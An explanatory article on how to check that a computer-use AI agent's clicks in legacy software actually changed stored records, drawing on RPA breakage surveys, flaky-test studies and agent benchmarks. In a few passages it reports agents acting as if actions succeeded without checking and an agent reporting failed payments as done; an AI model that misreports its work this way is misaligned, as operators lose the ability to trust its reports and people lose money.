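# Checking that an AI agent's actions took effect in software built for people

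## What an agent can and cannot know when it works through a screen

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its screen, mouse and keyboard, or the equivalent on a phone or in a browser. Companies use such agents to fill in forms, process invoices, copy figures between programs and test new software. The agent needs no special connection to the program. It receives a picture of the screen, picks a button or field, and sends the clicks and keystrokes that an office worker would.

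When an agent clicks a button, the user wants a lasting change, such as a stored address or a recorded payment. The click usually causes that change. When it doesn't, the screen can still look exactly as it does after a success, and an agent that relies on the screen alone will carry on with the next step. The agent therefore has to check separately whether its action took effect, which is difficult partly because it gets so little information back.

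### Observe, choose, send, observe again

The agent works in a cycle. It observes the screen, and its model requests an operation. The developer's program performs the operation on the computer and sends back a result, which the model reads before making its next request. The cycle ends when the model stops requesting operations. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for running the company's model Claude in this way, lists 17 operations that the model can request, including left-clicking at a pair of coordinates, typing text, pressing a key combination, waiting, and taking a screenshot.

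The result of a click contains almost no information. Anthropic requires an image only in response to the two actions that capture the screen, a full screenshot and a zoom into part of it. For nearly every other action, a short text such as "OK" is enough, and it means only that the developer's program sent the click without running into an error. OpenAI's "completed" status is similarly easy to misread. When an OpenAI model requests mouse and keyboard actions, the request arrives with this status before any of them have been carried out. OpenAI's developer guide explains that "completed" means the model has finished generating the request.

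The agent learns about its action from the next observation, which may be a screenshot that the model has to interpret much as a person would. It may also be an accessibility tree, the structured list of windows, buttons and fields that an operating system or browser gives to screen readers, which read interfaces aloud to blind users. An agent can get "button, Save, disabled" as text from the tree, where the screenshot shows a greyish patch. The agent can also read the structure of the web page itself when it works in a browser. Products mix these forms. OpenAI, for example, offers developers one set of tools built on screenshots and another that passes page text and controls to the model.

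The accessibility tree is more exact than the screenshot about what a control is and whether it is active. But the same program supplies both, so the tree is not independent evidence that an action took effect. For example, an account number that someone has typed but not yet saved looks saved in both.

Models also don't always check the screen after every action. Claude can request a short batch, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, and it sees the result only after the whole batch has run. Anthropic sensibly tells developers to stop a batch at the first failure, but a failure here means an error in the developer's own program. A click on the wrong field raises no error, so the batch continues and the text goes into that field.

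### Why old software gets worked through its screens

An agent can check its actions better through a programming interface (API), a set of commands that other programs can use, than through the screen, if the software offers one. The calling program sends a request with named values and gets back a structured result, such as the number of the changed record, perhaps the values now stored, or an error code with a reason. These replies can also mislead, since some APIs return "accepted" for work that is still waiting in a queue. But the API's developers define in advance what each reply means, and another program can test for it.

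An agent working through a screen sees pixels laid out for a person who knows the context, but the pixels don't contain that person's knowledge. For example, someone who has used an accounting program for ten years may know that the total in the corner is out of date until they press F5, or that a brief flicker in the bottom line means the record went through.

Many companies can automate their legacy systems only through the screen, because this older software offers no practical programming interface. AWS's *Announcing general availability of Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents* (2026) explains that large firms run critical processes on mainframes, resource-planning systems and in-house tools, which years of customization and undocumented logic have made too important to abandon and too costly to modernize. The product, which Amazon's cloud division released on June 30, 2026, gives an agent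 a managed cloud desktop from which it can operate such programs. GitHub (2026) makes a similar case for the computer-use feature of its Copilot assistant. The feature, in public preview since October 1, 2026, reads both accessible content and the visual context of desktop applications.

Undocumented logic also makes checking harder, because if nobody wrote down what the Save button does, the agent has no instructions for telling whether it worked.

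People have long automated old software through its screens using robotic process automation (RPA), in which scripts repeat fixed steps in a program's user interface without a model to interpret the screen. An AI agent replaces the fixed steps with a model that can cope when a button moves, but this doesn't by itself add a check that the task succeeded. In a sample task from Microsoft's *Automate web and desktop apps with computer use (preview)*, the agent opens an invoice, copies its data into a web form and submits the form, "no confirmation needed". The instructions include no step to check whether the invoice arrived.

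### A supplier's bank account and an invoice for 4,200 dollars

Suppose a company keeps its books in an old accounting program that runs on a machine in another building. Staff use it over remote desktop, which sends their clicks and keystrokes to that machine and sends back video of its screen. The records sit in a database on a third machine. One of the company's suppliers has changed banks, and someone has phoned the supplier to rule out fraud. An agent must now replace the supplier's account number, which ends in 3318, with a new one that ends in 7042, and then pay the supplier's open invoice of 4,200 dollars.

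The agent opens the supplier record, clears the account field, types the new number and clicks Save. Then it opens the invoice and clicks Pay.

The database here is the system of record, meaning the database or file that counts as the truth, whatever a screen shows. If it still lists the old account, 3318, when the payment goes out, the money goes there, and the agent's screen may look normal.

An agent can learn less about a program through remote desktop than it could if the program ran on its own machine. The accessibility tree of the agent's computer typically contains one window with a picture in it, and the fields of the accounting program are part of the picture. Software installed on the remote machine could read the tree there, if the company allows it and the old program fills the tree in properly. Microsoft's notes on stored passwords warn that password fields may not work in Citrix,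 a product for delivering remote desktops, or in other virtualized environments, which is a small sign of the same barrier.

Amazon's service has one setting for computer input, which lets an agent click, type and scroll, and a separate setting for computer vision, which lets it capture screenshots. AWS's *Access the MCP server* describes similar tools, with which an agent in a streamed session can click buttons, enter text, scroll and take screenshots. An agent with only these tools can learn the effects of its input only from screenshots.

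### What the screenshot leaves out

*Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026), which tests whether AI models understand what changed between two screenshots, divides the state of a desktop at time $t$ into five parts, $s_t = (v_t, h_t, p_t, r_t, c_t)$.

| Part of the state | What it covers | In the supplier case |
|---|---|---|
| $v$, visible interface | What the windows display | The supplier form, with 7042 in the account field |
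| $h$, hidden application state | Keyboard focus, selection, clipboard, unsaved edits | Whether the form still holds an unsaved change |
| $p$, persistent files or records | Saved documents, files, attachments | The account number in the database |
| $r$, running processes | Whether a program is alive or has hung | Whether the accounting program and the remote session still respond |
| $c$, task context | Instructions, corrections, safety limits | That 7042 is the right number and the invoice is unpaid |

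A screenshot is a rendering of the state, $o_t = R(s_t)$, that omits most of it. Different states can produce almost the same picture. Pillai and colleagues give the example of a document before and after saving, where the only visible difference may be one character in the title bar. In the supplier form there may be no difference. The account field shows 7042 before the agent clicks Save, after a save that worked, and after a save that failed.

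In symbols, there are states $s$ and $s'$ with $p \neq p'$ and $R(s) = R(s')$. Where that holds exactly, no model can tell the two states apart from the picture, because the picture doesn't show the difference. Better models help when the pictures differ slightly, but only if the difference is still visible in the screenshot the model receives. Sample code from Anthropic shrinks large screenshots to fit the model's image limits, and its formula reduces a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels to about 1,430 by 804. This is one reason for the zoom operation, which lets the model read status-bar text and other small print at full resolution.

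The screen can also change when nothing that matters has happened. The paper's example is a blinking cursor, but a taskbar clock or an incoming chat message would also change the screen. A check that tests only whether the screen changed after the click will pass in any of these cases, even if the click did nothing.

A screenshot taken after a click may show the screen before the click took effect, because the model's computation, the delivery of remote input, the drawing of the window and the screen capture all run at their own pace. The desktop may also have passed through states between two screenshots that the agent never observed. Pillai and colleagues built a test from recordings of people at work, using pairs of screenshots in which the second was taken at the end of a one-second window after each action. Human reviewers had to discard the pairs in which the second screenshot did not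 clearly reflect the action. The causes Pillai and colleagues name include slow drawing, notifications, background processes and incomplete saves. In a separate task, models had to put three screenshots from one recording into chronological order, and the best model ordered about 65 percent of the sets correctly.

The list of five parts explains nothing by itself, and the recordings behind it are simpler than the supplier case. They come from a Linux desktop whose browser tasks used local files and no network, so a persistent record there is mostly a file on the same machine, whereas the supplier's account number is stored two machines away. Task context belongs more to the assignment than to the computer, but it is on the list because it can change what a screen means. The same message, "Payment of 4,200.00 recorded", means success if the invoice was open and a duplicate payment if a colleague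 had already paid it that morning.

### Where a click on Save can get lost

After the model requests an action, the action passes through input delivery, the application, the server and storage. It can fail at any of these stages, and some failures are easier to detect from the screen than others.

The click starts as a pair of coordinates, which the developer's program converts to a position on the real display. The operating system then passes the click to the remote-desktop window, and the network carries it to the accounting machine. If the developer shrank the screenshot and forgot to scale the coordinates back up, every click lands in the wrong place; this is the first fault in Anthropic's troubleshooting table. A notification may cover the Save button and receive the click instead. The new account number may go into the supplier's telephone field because that field had the keyboard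 focus. If the remote session has frozen, its window may keep showing the last picture it received, so the agent reads a form that is minutes old. Often the screen doesn't change, but this is an unreliable sign of failure because in some old programs a successful save changes nothing visible either.

Even if the click reaches the accounting program, the change may not take effect. The program may ignore the click because it is still busy with the previous command. It may reject the number because a check digit is wrong, and print the reason in small type at the bottom of the window. Or it may open a dialog asking whether the user really wants to change the bank details, and wait. The screen is most useful in these cases, because the program that made the decision also draws the screen. The agent still has to notice the grey button or the line of small type while the account field continues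 to show 7042.

In many business programs, a server applies the company's rules and saves changes to the database. The server may reject an agent's change to a supplier's bank details because a colleague has the same record open, or because the agent's login allows it to view the details but not edit them. Carefully written programs wait for the server's response before showing a result. Others show "Saved" as soon as they send the request, and the rejection appears some seconds later, after the agent has taken its screenshot and moved on to the invoice. The server can also make a change but have its response lost on the way back, so the screen shows a timeout error for an action that worked. The obvious reaction to a timeout is to click again, which does little harm when updating bank details but could pay an invoice twice.

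The screen is least reliable as evidence of the last step, storage. The server may accept the new account number but hold it for a nightly batch run or until a second employee approves it. The database may undo the whole transaction because one part of it failed. The write may also succeed on the wrong record, if the company has two entries for the same supplier and the invoice belongs to the other one. In each case the screen may show "Record updated", which is accurate in the sense that the server received an update or the database changed a record. Similarly, "Payment created" may mean that the money has left the account, or that the program has added a 4,200-dollar payment to a list that goes to the bank at six o'clock.

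### Closing the loop, and around what

A script that clicks Save, waits two seconds, opens the invoice and clicks Pay works in an open loop because it sends the same commands in the same order whatever happens. In a closed loop, the agent checks the result of each action and uses it to choose the next one. For example, it clicks Save, checks whether the database holds 7042, and opens the invoice only if it does.

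Screenshots alone don't show which of these an agent is doing. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes acts as if its actions had succeeded without checking, and suggests prompting it to take a screenshot after every step, describe in one sentence what it shows, and move on only after confirming success. This is a real improvement, but it checks only the visible interface, not the stored record. An agent could follow the advice exactly, report truthfully that the field shows 7042, and still pay the old account.

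An OpenAI exercise for developers checks an action's effect outside the screen. On an isolated Linux desktop, software types a short dispatch note into an editor and saves it, first with fixed actions and then, optionally, with a model choosing them. The sample program then reads the saved file directly. The file is a second channel, a source of evidence about the effect other than the screen on which the agent acted. The requirement that the file contain the note is a postcondition, a statement written before acting of what must be true afterwards if the action worked. The live run also has a precondition, something that must be true just before an action for it to do what the user intends. The program will not start if the note is already in the file, because a note left by an earlier run would make the check pass even if the new run failed.

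The accounting program offers no such file, and the agent may not be allowed to read the database. The agent could close the supplier record, search for it again and check which number appears. It would still be relying on the screen, but the program would have to fetch the record again, unless it displays a copy kept in memory.

A completion verifier, which is a program or model, must also judge whether the whole task is done, in this case both the new bank details and the payment. In the simplest agent loop, only the acting model fills this role, and the loop treats the task as complete when the model stops requesting actions. OpenAI advises developers to check the actual outcome and not to rely only on the model's final answer.

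A check can wrongly report success or failure. A silent failure is an action or task that failed without any error signal, as when the bank change disappears from the nightly queue and no error appears anywhere. A check that looks for the words "Record updated" will then give a false confirmation, which is a report that the action worked when it did not. A false confirmation on Save can send 4,200 dollars to the wrong account. A false alarm is a report of failure about an action that worked, as when the server completes the payment and the agent trusts the timeout message. The agent may then pay again, sending the right account 8,400 dollars in total.

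An action is idempotent if doing it several times leaves the same result as doing it once. The second payment is possible because paying is not idempotent. Setting the account number to 7042 is idempotent, so after a doubtful save the agent can safely set it again, as long as it clears the field before typing. Otherwise the form may end up with the digits twice.

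## What robotic process automation showed

Companies used RPA scripts, usually called bots, long before AI agents, and have learned a good deal about how bots fail. A script can't misunderstand its instructions, so when one fails, the cause is usually the screen, the timing or a missing check. AI agents face the same three problems.

### How a script finds a button

A script has to locate the Save button before clicking it. In the crudest method, the developer stores the button's coordinates, and the script clicks that point on every run, whatever is there. With image matching, the script compares the screen with a stored picture of the button and clicks where the two match closely enough. With a selector, the script searches the operating system's or browser's list of controls for one with certain properties, such as the button named Save in the window named Supplier.

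Web testers call a selector a locator. Kluge and Stocco (2025) describe locators as commands that identify an element by properties such as its identifier, its text or its path through the page's structure. *AutoRPA* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents write RPA scripts. In one example, a search for an editable field with the text "password" replaces a hard-coded click at position (144.5, 278.0), so the action still works if the field moves.

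Each method copes with some changes to the screen and not with others.

| | The button moves | A dialog opens over the form | The page loads slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | The click lands on whatever now occupies the spot | The click lands on the dialog, perhaps on one of its buttons | The click lands on the previous screen or a blank one |
| Image match | The script finds the button if its size and look are the same | The script finds nothing, or clicks a visible button that the dialog has disabled | The script waits and then stops, or matches the same button on the previous screen |
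| Selector | The script usually finds the button, unless the selector depends on its place in the page structure | The button is still in the list, so the script may try to click it behind the dialog | The button may be missing, or present before its data have arrived |

Selectors withstand visible changes better than the other methods here, but changes that no user would notice can break them. Brisset, Rouvoy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Leveraging Flexible Tree Matching to Repair Broken Locators in Web Automation Scripts* that an imperceptible update to a website can substantially rearrange the underlying page structure. They name locators as the major cause of breakage in web automation scripts, including tests, crawlers and RPA.

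In the supplier example, the accounting program appears over remote desktop as a picture, so a script often can't use selectors. The developer then has to use images and coordinates instead.

### Scripts that stop and scripts that carry on

A loud failure stops the script with an error. The work waits or employees do it themselves until someone repairs the script, but the company knows that something went wrong. After a silent failure, the script carries on, often on the wrong screen, and its log shows the run as completed.

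Suppose an update to the accounting program adds a confirmation dialog after Save, "Change bank details for this supplier?", with Yes and No buttons. If the script next uses a selector to find the invoice list, and the dialog blocks the list, the search times out and the script stops before it pays anyone.

Another script might use the keyboard. After saving, it presses Escape to close the supplier form, then a shortcut that opens the invoice list from anywhere in the program. Pressing Escape now answers No to the new question, and the program discards account number 7042. The shortcut still works, so the script opens the invoice and pays 4,200 dollars to the old account, 3318, without an error at any step.

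Many selector failures raise an error because the tool searches for an element and doesn't find it. Clicks at fixed coordinates and keyboard shortcuts involve no search, so they give no such warning. RPA tools also commonly let developers mark a step as "continue on error", which is convenient for closing a pop-up that may not appear but dangerous for clicking Save.

Developers can add checks to catch failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. The *AutoRPA* password example includes an assertion, a line of code that stops the script if a condition is false. This one stops the script if it can't find the password field. Checking that the text was then entered in the field would take a second assertion. Chen and colleagues let their system add assertions about outcomes too, but don't require them.

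### What companies report about broken bots

The most widely quoted figures on how often bots break come from two vendor-funded surveys. Tricentis (2020), which sells test automation and RPA software, commissioned the consultancy Forrester to survey companies with existing RPA programs. Forty-five percent dealt with broken bots at least weekly. According to QA Financial, a trade publication, Forrester questioned 271 US decision-makers, and a broken bot usually took a day to fix. The leading causes were system issues and changes to applications.

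The RPA vendor Robocorp (2022) reported on an online survey of RPA users, mainly IT teams, from May of that year. Of those surveyed, 69 percent had bots break at least once a week, and 41 percent needed more than five hours to fix one. IDM's *Broken Bots challenge RPA users* puts the share with weekly breakages at 84 percent in finance, 80 percent in healthcare and 70 percent in manufacturing.

Both sponsors sold solutions to the problems they reported. Tricentis, which sells an approach with little or no code, reported that companies with heavily scripted bots had more trouble with breakage. Robocorp, which was marketing what it called the second generation of RPA, concluded that the first generation was falling short. The surveys asked different groups of people, so the rise from 45 to 69 percent isn't evidence that bots got worse.

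The figures also count companies, but breakages per bot or per thousand cases would be more useful. If a company runs $n$ bots and each independently has probability $p$ of breaking in a given week, the chance of at least one breakage that week is $1-(1-p)^n$. With 100 bots that each break about once in two years, this chance is 62 percent, so a company could see broken bots in most weeks even though each bot is fairly dependable. Respondents can also report only the breakages they noticed, so the surveys miss almost all silent failures.

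*Automating the Enterprise with Foundation Models* (Wornow, Narayan and colleagues, 2024) presents two case studies, based on interviews with leaders of RPA projects at a hospital and at a large company that sells to other businesses. The hospital spent about 18 months and tens of thousands of dollars on a billing bot that handled two narrow workflows, for one insurer and one department, and saved roughly a fifth of one employee's time. Quarterly updates to the hospital's electronic health record and constant changes to insurers' websites broke the bot, and the hospital eventually had to build a custom API for it. The hospital also paid the vendor to supervise the bot, but its own managers still had to review the output by hand.

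The company's bot processed invoices. Getting it into production took over 12 months, a $150,000 contract and another $100,000 for consultants. It was 60 percent accurate at launch and 95 percent accurate after six more months of work. Five employees working with the bot could then do what had taken 20. But two full-time employees had to monitor it, fix problems, add new input formats and inspect its output, and an outside firm reviewed batches manually.

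All this checking makes sense because the company put the cost of a wrongly processed invoice in the tens of thousands of dollars. If the 95 percent refers to invoices, one in 20 was still wrong. Even at 10,000 dollars an error, uncaught mistakes would cost an average of 500 dollars for every invoice the bot processed. Neither organization extended RPA to other workflows.

These are the recollections of people at two organizations. Wornow and colleagues don't define accuracy, and they were proposing an AI system to replace RPA, including a model that checks finished work. Still, both organizations had people inspecting the output, which a company needs only if some wrong results arrive without an error message.

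### Running time as a cheap warning sign

In *Towards Discovering Erratic Behavior in Robotic Process Automation with Statistical Process Control*, Průcha (2023) looked for a sign of trouble that companies could find in data they already had. Průcha collected the processing time of every case in 12 real automated processes, ten in banking and two in human resources. Each process had between about 90 and about 1,650 cases. Success rates ranged from 5 to 100 percent, with a median of 92 percent.

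Of the measures of variation that Průcha tried, the coefficient of mean deviation had the closest relationship with success. It is the average distance of the running times from their mean, divided by the mean:

$$\mathrm{CMD}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|x_i-\mu|}{\mu}$$

Here $x_i$ is the time for case $i$, $n$ is the number of cases and $\mu$ is the mean time. For example, if five bank-detail changes take 40, 42, 38, 41 and 39 seconds, the coefficient is 0.03. If the last change takes nine seconds instead, the coefficient rises to 0.29. The short run is worth checking because the script may have skipped a screen or stopped early.

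Across the 12 processes, the correlation between this coefficient and the success rate was -0.91, so processes with more erratic running times succeeded much less often. Excluding one process with a success rate of 5 percent weakens the correlation in Průcha's published figures to about -0.83, which is still strong.

The choice of processes is a bigger limitation. The troubled bots had only just gone into production, when a new environment often causes problems, while the smoothly running ones had run for more than two years and had been optimized several times. Comparing new, failing bots with mature ones tends to produce a strong correlation. In a company whose bots all succeed 95 to 99 percent of the time, the correlation with running time might be much weaker.

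Individual processes also show why no single threshold would work. Two had nearly the same coefficient, 0.34 and 0.36, but succeeded 69 and 91 percent of the time. The process with a perfect record varied slightly more than one that succeeded 82 percent of the time. The share of unusually long or short cases had almost no relationship with success (a correlation of 0.19). Because Průcha compared whole processes, the study does not show whether unusual runs are more likely to fail.

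Running time is still worth recording because it requires only start and end times, not access to the accounting database. Operators can compare each run with the same bot's history and first check the stored records for runs that were much shorter or longer than usual. A normal running time doesn't show that the action took effect, because a rejected save can take as long as a successful one. Running time will probably be a noisier signal for AI agents, since the model may take a different number of steps each time.

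### What unreliable tests add

Software testers have documented similar failures much better. An automated interface test operates a program as an RPA script does, then compares the result with an expected value. Developers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with no change to the program or the test. Many developers publish their tests, diagnoses and repairs, so researchers can study the causes without relying on managers' recollections.

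Romano, Song and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis of UI-based Flaky Tests*, examined 235 flaky tests from 62 web and Android projects. The largest group, 45.1 percent of the tests (52.0 percent on the web and 32.5 percent on mobile), failed because the test didn't wait properly for something to finish. Of these, 61 acted before the program had finished drawing part of the interface, 26 got the timing of an animation wrong, and 19 didn't wait for data from the network.

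In one project, the test waited until a button was displayed and then clicked it, but a dialog's background shade could still be covering the button. In another, the test created a label and looked it up before the server had stored it. The lookup found nothing, so the test reported a failure even though the label was only delayed. A check on the supplier's new account number could raise the same kind of false alarm if it ran too soon after Save.

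In a third project, the testing framework sent a click that the phone registered as a long press, which opened a menu with the option "Remove" instead of a website. The test failed because it checked for the website. An RPA script without that check would have sent its next click with the Remove menu open. Timing and input errors that would fail a test can easily go unnoticed in RPA, because the script may not include a check for the expected result.

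Developers dealt with 73 of the 235 tests by removing them, but a company can't remove the process that pays its invoices. They corrected the waiting mechanism in 43 cases and added or lengthened a delay in 21. One project raised a delay from three seconds to ten, which Romano and colleagues note makes the failure less likely but doesn't remove its cause.

Waiting for a particular element is usually better than waiting for a fixed time, but it can still fail. *Time-based Repair for Asynchronous Wait Flaky Tests in Web Testing* (2023) classifies 49 flaky tests by the kind of wait at which they failed. Thirty-four failed while waiting for something on the page, and 15 while waiting for a fixed time. These failures show that an element can be the wrong thing to wait for, as with the covered button. The counts leave out the tests that worked, so they can't show which kind of wait fails more often.

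Romano and colleagues found their tests by searching for words such as "flaky" in developers' messages and closed issues. Their percentages therefore describe problems that developers recognized and mostly dealt with, and aren't failure rates for RPA. The list of causes still applies to RPA, because an RPA script sends the same kinds of clicks to the same kinds of interfaces as these tests do.

The hospital's trouble with insurers' websites looks fairly typical, as research on web tests also confirms that maintenance doesn't end with one repair. Hammoudi, Rothermel and Tonella (2016), in *Why do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?*, counted 1,065 breakages of recorded tests across 453 versions of popular web applications. *Who's to Blame?*, a 2025 study of tests on real websites, found that 81.7 percent of repaired tests broke again within six months, mostly for similar reasons.

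### A script and an agent on the same laboratory portal

*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) compared a script with an AI agent. A physician in Brazil needed mammography and breast ultrasound reports from a laboratory's web portal, which was not connected to the platform that held the patients' records. The script used Playwright, a browser automation library, while the agent navigated the portal using Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small and inexpensive model.

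Both processed the same 69 patients twice, seven days apart. Four weren't registered with the laboratory, which left 65. For each exam on the portal, the software had to download the report only if it was relevant. Letters about preparing for surgery had similar names and were easy to confuse with the reports. The two rounds involved 456 decisions, and in 142 of them the correct choice was to download the report.

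| Result over both rounds | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Required reports downloaded, out of 142 | 142 | 137 |
| Unwanted or duplicate documents downloaded | 5 | 11 |
| Accuracy (correct decisions) | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Precision (downloads that were wanted) | 96.60% | 92.57% |
| Recall (wanted reports that were downloaded) | 100% | 96.48% |
| F1-score (combines precision and recall) | 98.27% | 94.48% |
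| Time per patient | 16.07 s | 207.21 s |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |
| Patients with "complete downloads" | 100% | 100% |

The script was more accurate than the agent, about 13 times as fast and about six times cheaper. Its accuracy also varied less between rounds, by 0.44 percentage points compared with 3.51 for the agent. The agent downloaded 66 of the 71 reports it should have in the first round, and all 71 a week later.

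The last row of the table can't be right for the agent. Schulz and colleagues define a complete download as a patient for whom the software collected every expected exam. If five reports were missing in the first round, at least one patient's set was incomplete. Yet they conclude from the 100 percent scores that the script and the agent were equally reliable. The paper doesn't explain the contradiction. The completion figure may have come from the software's own records of finished patients, and the count of missing reports from a comparison with a reference list. Comparing the number of files with the number of expected exams would have revealed the missing reports.

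The script made silent errors of its own. Schulz and colleagues traced its five unwanted downloads to how it picked out the report on the page. The portal displayed documents in frames, which are pages embedded within a page, and the script selected the largest. When that was the wrong frame, or the right one was still loading, the script saved a file anyway and moved on to the next exam. Schulz and colleagues corrected the selection and saw no more of these errors in later tests.

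If the script couldn't retrieve the report as a file, it tried other methods, ending with printing the web page to a PDF. This fallback keeps the work going, but it produces a file even when the page shows the wrong thing. The script checked the text for phrases typical of the surgical letters, which can catch that known wrong document, but a half-loaded page contains none of those phrases and would presumably pass. Checking for something every correct report must contain, such as the patient's name and the exam date, would be stricter.

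The agent navigated and chose what to open, but ordinary code filtered the exams, captured the PDFs and removed duplicates, so the comparison wasn't purely between AI and code. A stronger model might well have missed fewer reports, and Schulz and colleagues suggest testing other models. But on a stable portal that a script can already handle, the agent would have to become much faster and cheaper to match the script.

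### When the interface changes

The main argument for using an agent is that it can adapt when an interface changes. The study couldn't test this because the portal's layout stayed the same throughout. Microsoft makes this argument for its own computer-use product, saying that bots with fixed selectors used to break whenever a web form changed. For stable interfaces, Microsoft recommends keeping classic RPA.

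One task in *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) was to copy employee data from a spreadsheet into a web form whose fields moved after every round. A script made with UiPath, a common RPA product, succeeded in all ten runs. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 had only one run, which failed because its session froze after several actions. Until then, it had consistently found the moved fields.

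This result provides little evidence about whether agents can cope with moving fields, because the failure had another cause. It does show that a script can work when the layout changes, since the script handled every new arrangement after the developer spent about 15 minutes correcting selectors. Moving fields is a weak test of adaptability if their names stay the same.

The agent did better on the other tasks. It succeeded in nine of ten runs at watching a stock price and in six of ten at extracting invoice data, while the script succeeded every time. With so few runs, the difference on invoices wasn't statistically significant. Preparing the agent for the invoice task took about 15 minutes, compared with about four hours for the script. Průcha and colleagues tested a model from 2025.

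*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) tested changes more systematically, on 355 tasks in three web applications. The agents learned reusable procedures on one version of a site, then attempted the same tasks on that version and on a changed one, each with and without added disturbances. Automatic checks of the final state determined success. The agents completed 41.0 percent of tasks without added disturbances. This fell to 35.2 percent when the researchers altered the layout and the properties that selectors use, and to 18.7 percent when dialogs blocked the page.

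The agents coped fairly well with moved and renamed controls, but unexpected dialogs cut their success by more than half. Chen and colleagues recovered some of this loss by adding a step that compares possible actions with what the current page allows before the agent chooses one. This raised success with blocking dialogs from 26.7 to 33.2 percent on the original version of the sites and from 17.8 to 20.0 percent on the changed version.

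These experiments used smaller models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the best current agents would probably score higher. They also didn't include a fixed script, so they can't show whether an agent handles the same change better than a script does. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) could isolate the effect of a change more precisely, because it has 82 task variants that each change a single control, for example by replacing a pop-up calendar with a typed date. But its leaderboard combines the variants with the original tasks, so it doesn't show the effect separately.

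*AutoRPA* suggests a way to combine the two methods. An agent works out how to do a task and turns the solution into a script, which then handles similar tasks with 82 to 96 percent fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes. If the script fails during construction, the agent takes over from the point of failure, and the system uses the agent's solution to repair the script. The repair depends on detecting the failure. The benchmark environment did this in the paper, but a company paying suppliers through an old accounting program would need its own check on the stored account number and the payment.

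## What benchmarks of computer-use agents show

Researchers mostly measure computer-use agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a common scoring method. OSWorld, a widely used benchmark, has 369 tasks on a Linux computer, in programs such as LibreOffice, Thunderbird and Chrome. The best agents complete about 90 percent of the short tasks in one newer version, OSWorld-Verified, but fewer than half of the long tasks in another, OSWorld 2.0.

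### The script that runs after the agent stops

An OSWorld task begins on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the benchmark software has set up for the task. The agent works until it stops or runs out of steps. A script written for that task then fetches the relevant files, settings or application data and compares them with what the task required. The score depends on this final state, so an agent gets no credit for merely reporting success.

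Other benchmarks check different evidence that a task was completed. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) compare five of them in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*. WorkArena, which uses the business platform ServiceNow, checks the stored records and fields. WebArena checks a combination of the agent's answer, the page address and the state of the page. AssistantBench, whose tasks are questions about the open web, compares the agent's answer with a reference answer.

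For the supplier task, an OSWorld-style script would open the accounting database after the run and check that the supplier's record contains account number 7042 and that exactly one payment of 4,200 dollars went to that account. An agent working in a company usually has neither access to the database nor the expected result in a form that a program can test. It also can't wait until the end of the run, because it has to check the account number before it pays.

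A benchmark score measures how often an agent completes the task, not how often it correctly reports whether it did. Suppose two agents each complete 86 of 100 payments correctly. One reports all 100 as done, and the other flags the 14 failures for an employee. Both get the same score, but the company using the first agent doesn't know that 14 payments went wrong.

### Short tasks, and scores above the human baseline

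In OSWorld's original evaluation, people completed 72.36 percent of the tasks and the best model completed 12.24 percent, according to Pillai and colleagues. By July 2026 the leading agents had passed 85 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version with better tasks and checks. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results updated on August 7, lists the best agent at 90.2 percent. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0 percent in a single run, with at most 100 steps per task and without the accessibility tree.

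The human baseline was measured on the original version, and people might also do better on the corrected tasks. Even so, agents have clearly become good at this kind of work, but the tasks are small. They take a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps, and most involve one program.

### Long tasks, and two ways to count them

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, replaced these with 108 long workflows. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 needed 318 tool calls on average. In one task, the agent files an expense claim through an old reimbursement portal. It has to follow a PDF guide, find the right amount among messy receipts, compare emails with bank charges, and get the employee's details from an earlier report. A new email can arrive partway through and change what the claim should contain.

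A script again checks the final state, this time against an average of 27 checkpoints per task. AI models judge what ordinary code can't, such as whether an email suits its context, and these judgments make up 11.5 percent of the total score. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that full completion is the share of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, while the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints passed. An agent that passes 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints gets a partial score of 96 percent for that task but no full completion. If the missing checkpoint is the supplier's account number, full completion is the measure that matters.

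The best agent in the June 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 percent of the tasks in full. Newer models have done considerably better, according to results collected by Steel.dev, an independent leaderboard.

| Model or agent | Partial score | Full completion | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.3% | Simular, a co-author of the benchmark |
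| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | not listed | OpenAI, on the offline tasks only |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | The benchmark's authors |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | The benchmark's authors |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the runs used different releases, tasks and grading. The offline version, for example, has 82 of the 108 tasks (*RSIAgent*, 2026). Companies also tend to announce the partial score, so an agent can be advertised with a score above 70 percent and still leave most of the tasks unfinished.

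The newer agents are faster too. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task in a timing simulation, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better computer use, so the table probably understates what the newest agents can do.

### Why long tasks go wrong

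Task length explains part of the gap between the two benchmarks. In the June tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20 to 24 percent of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Errors build up over many steps, and the strict count excludes any task with an error.

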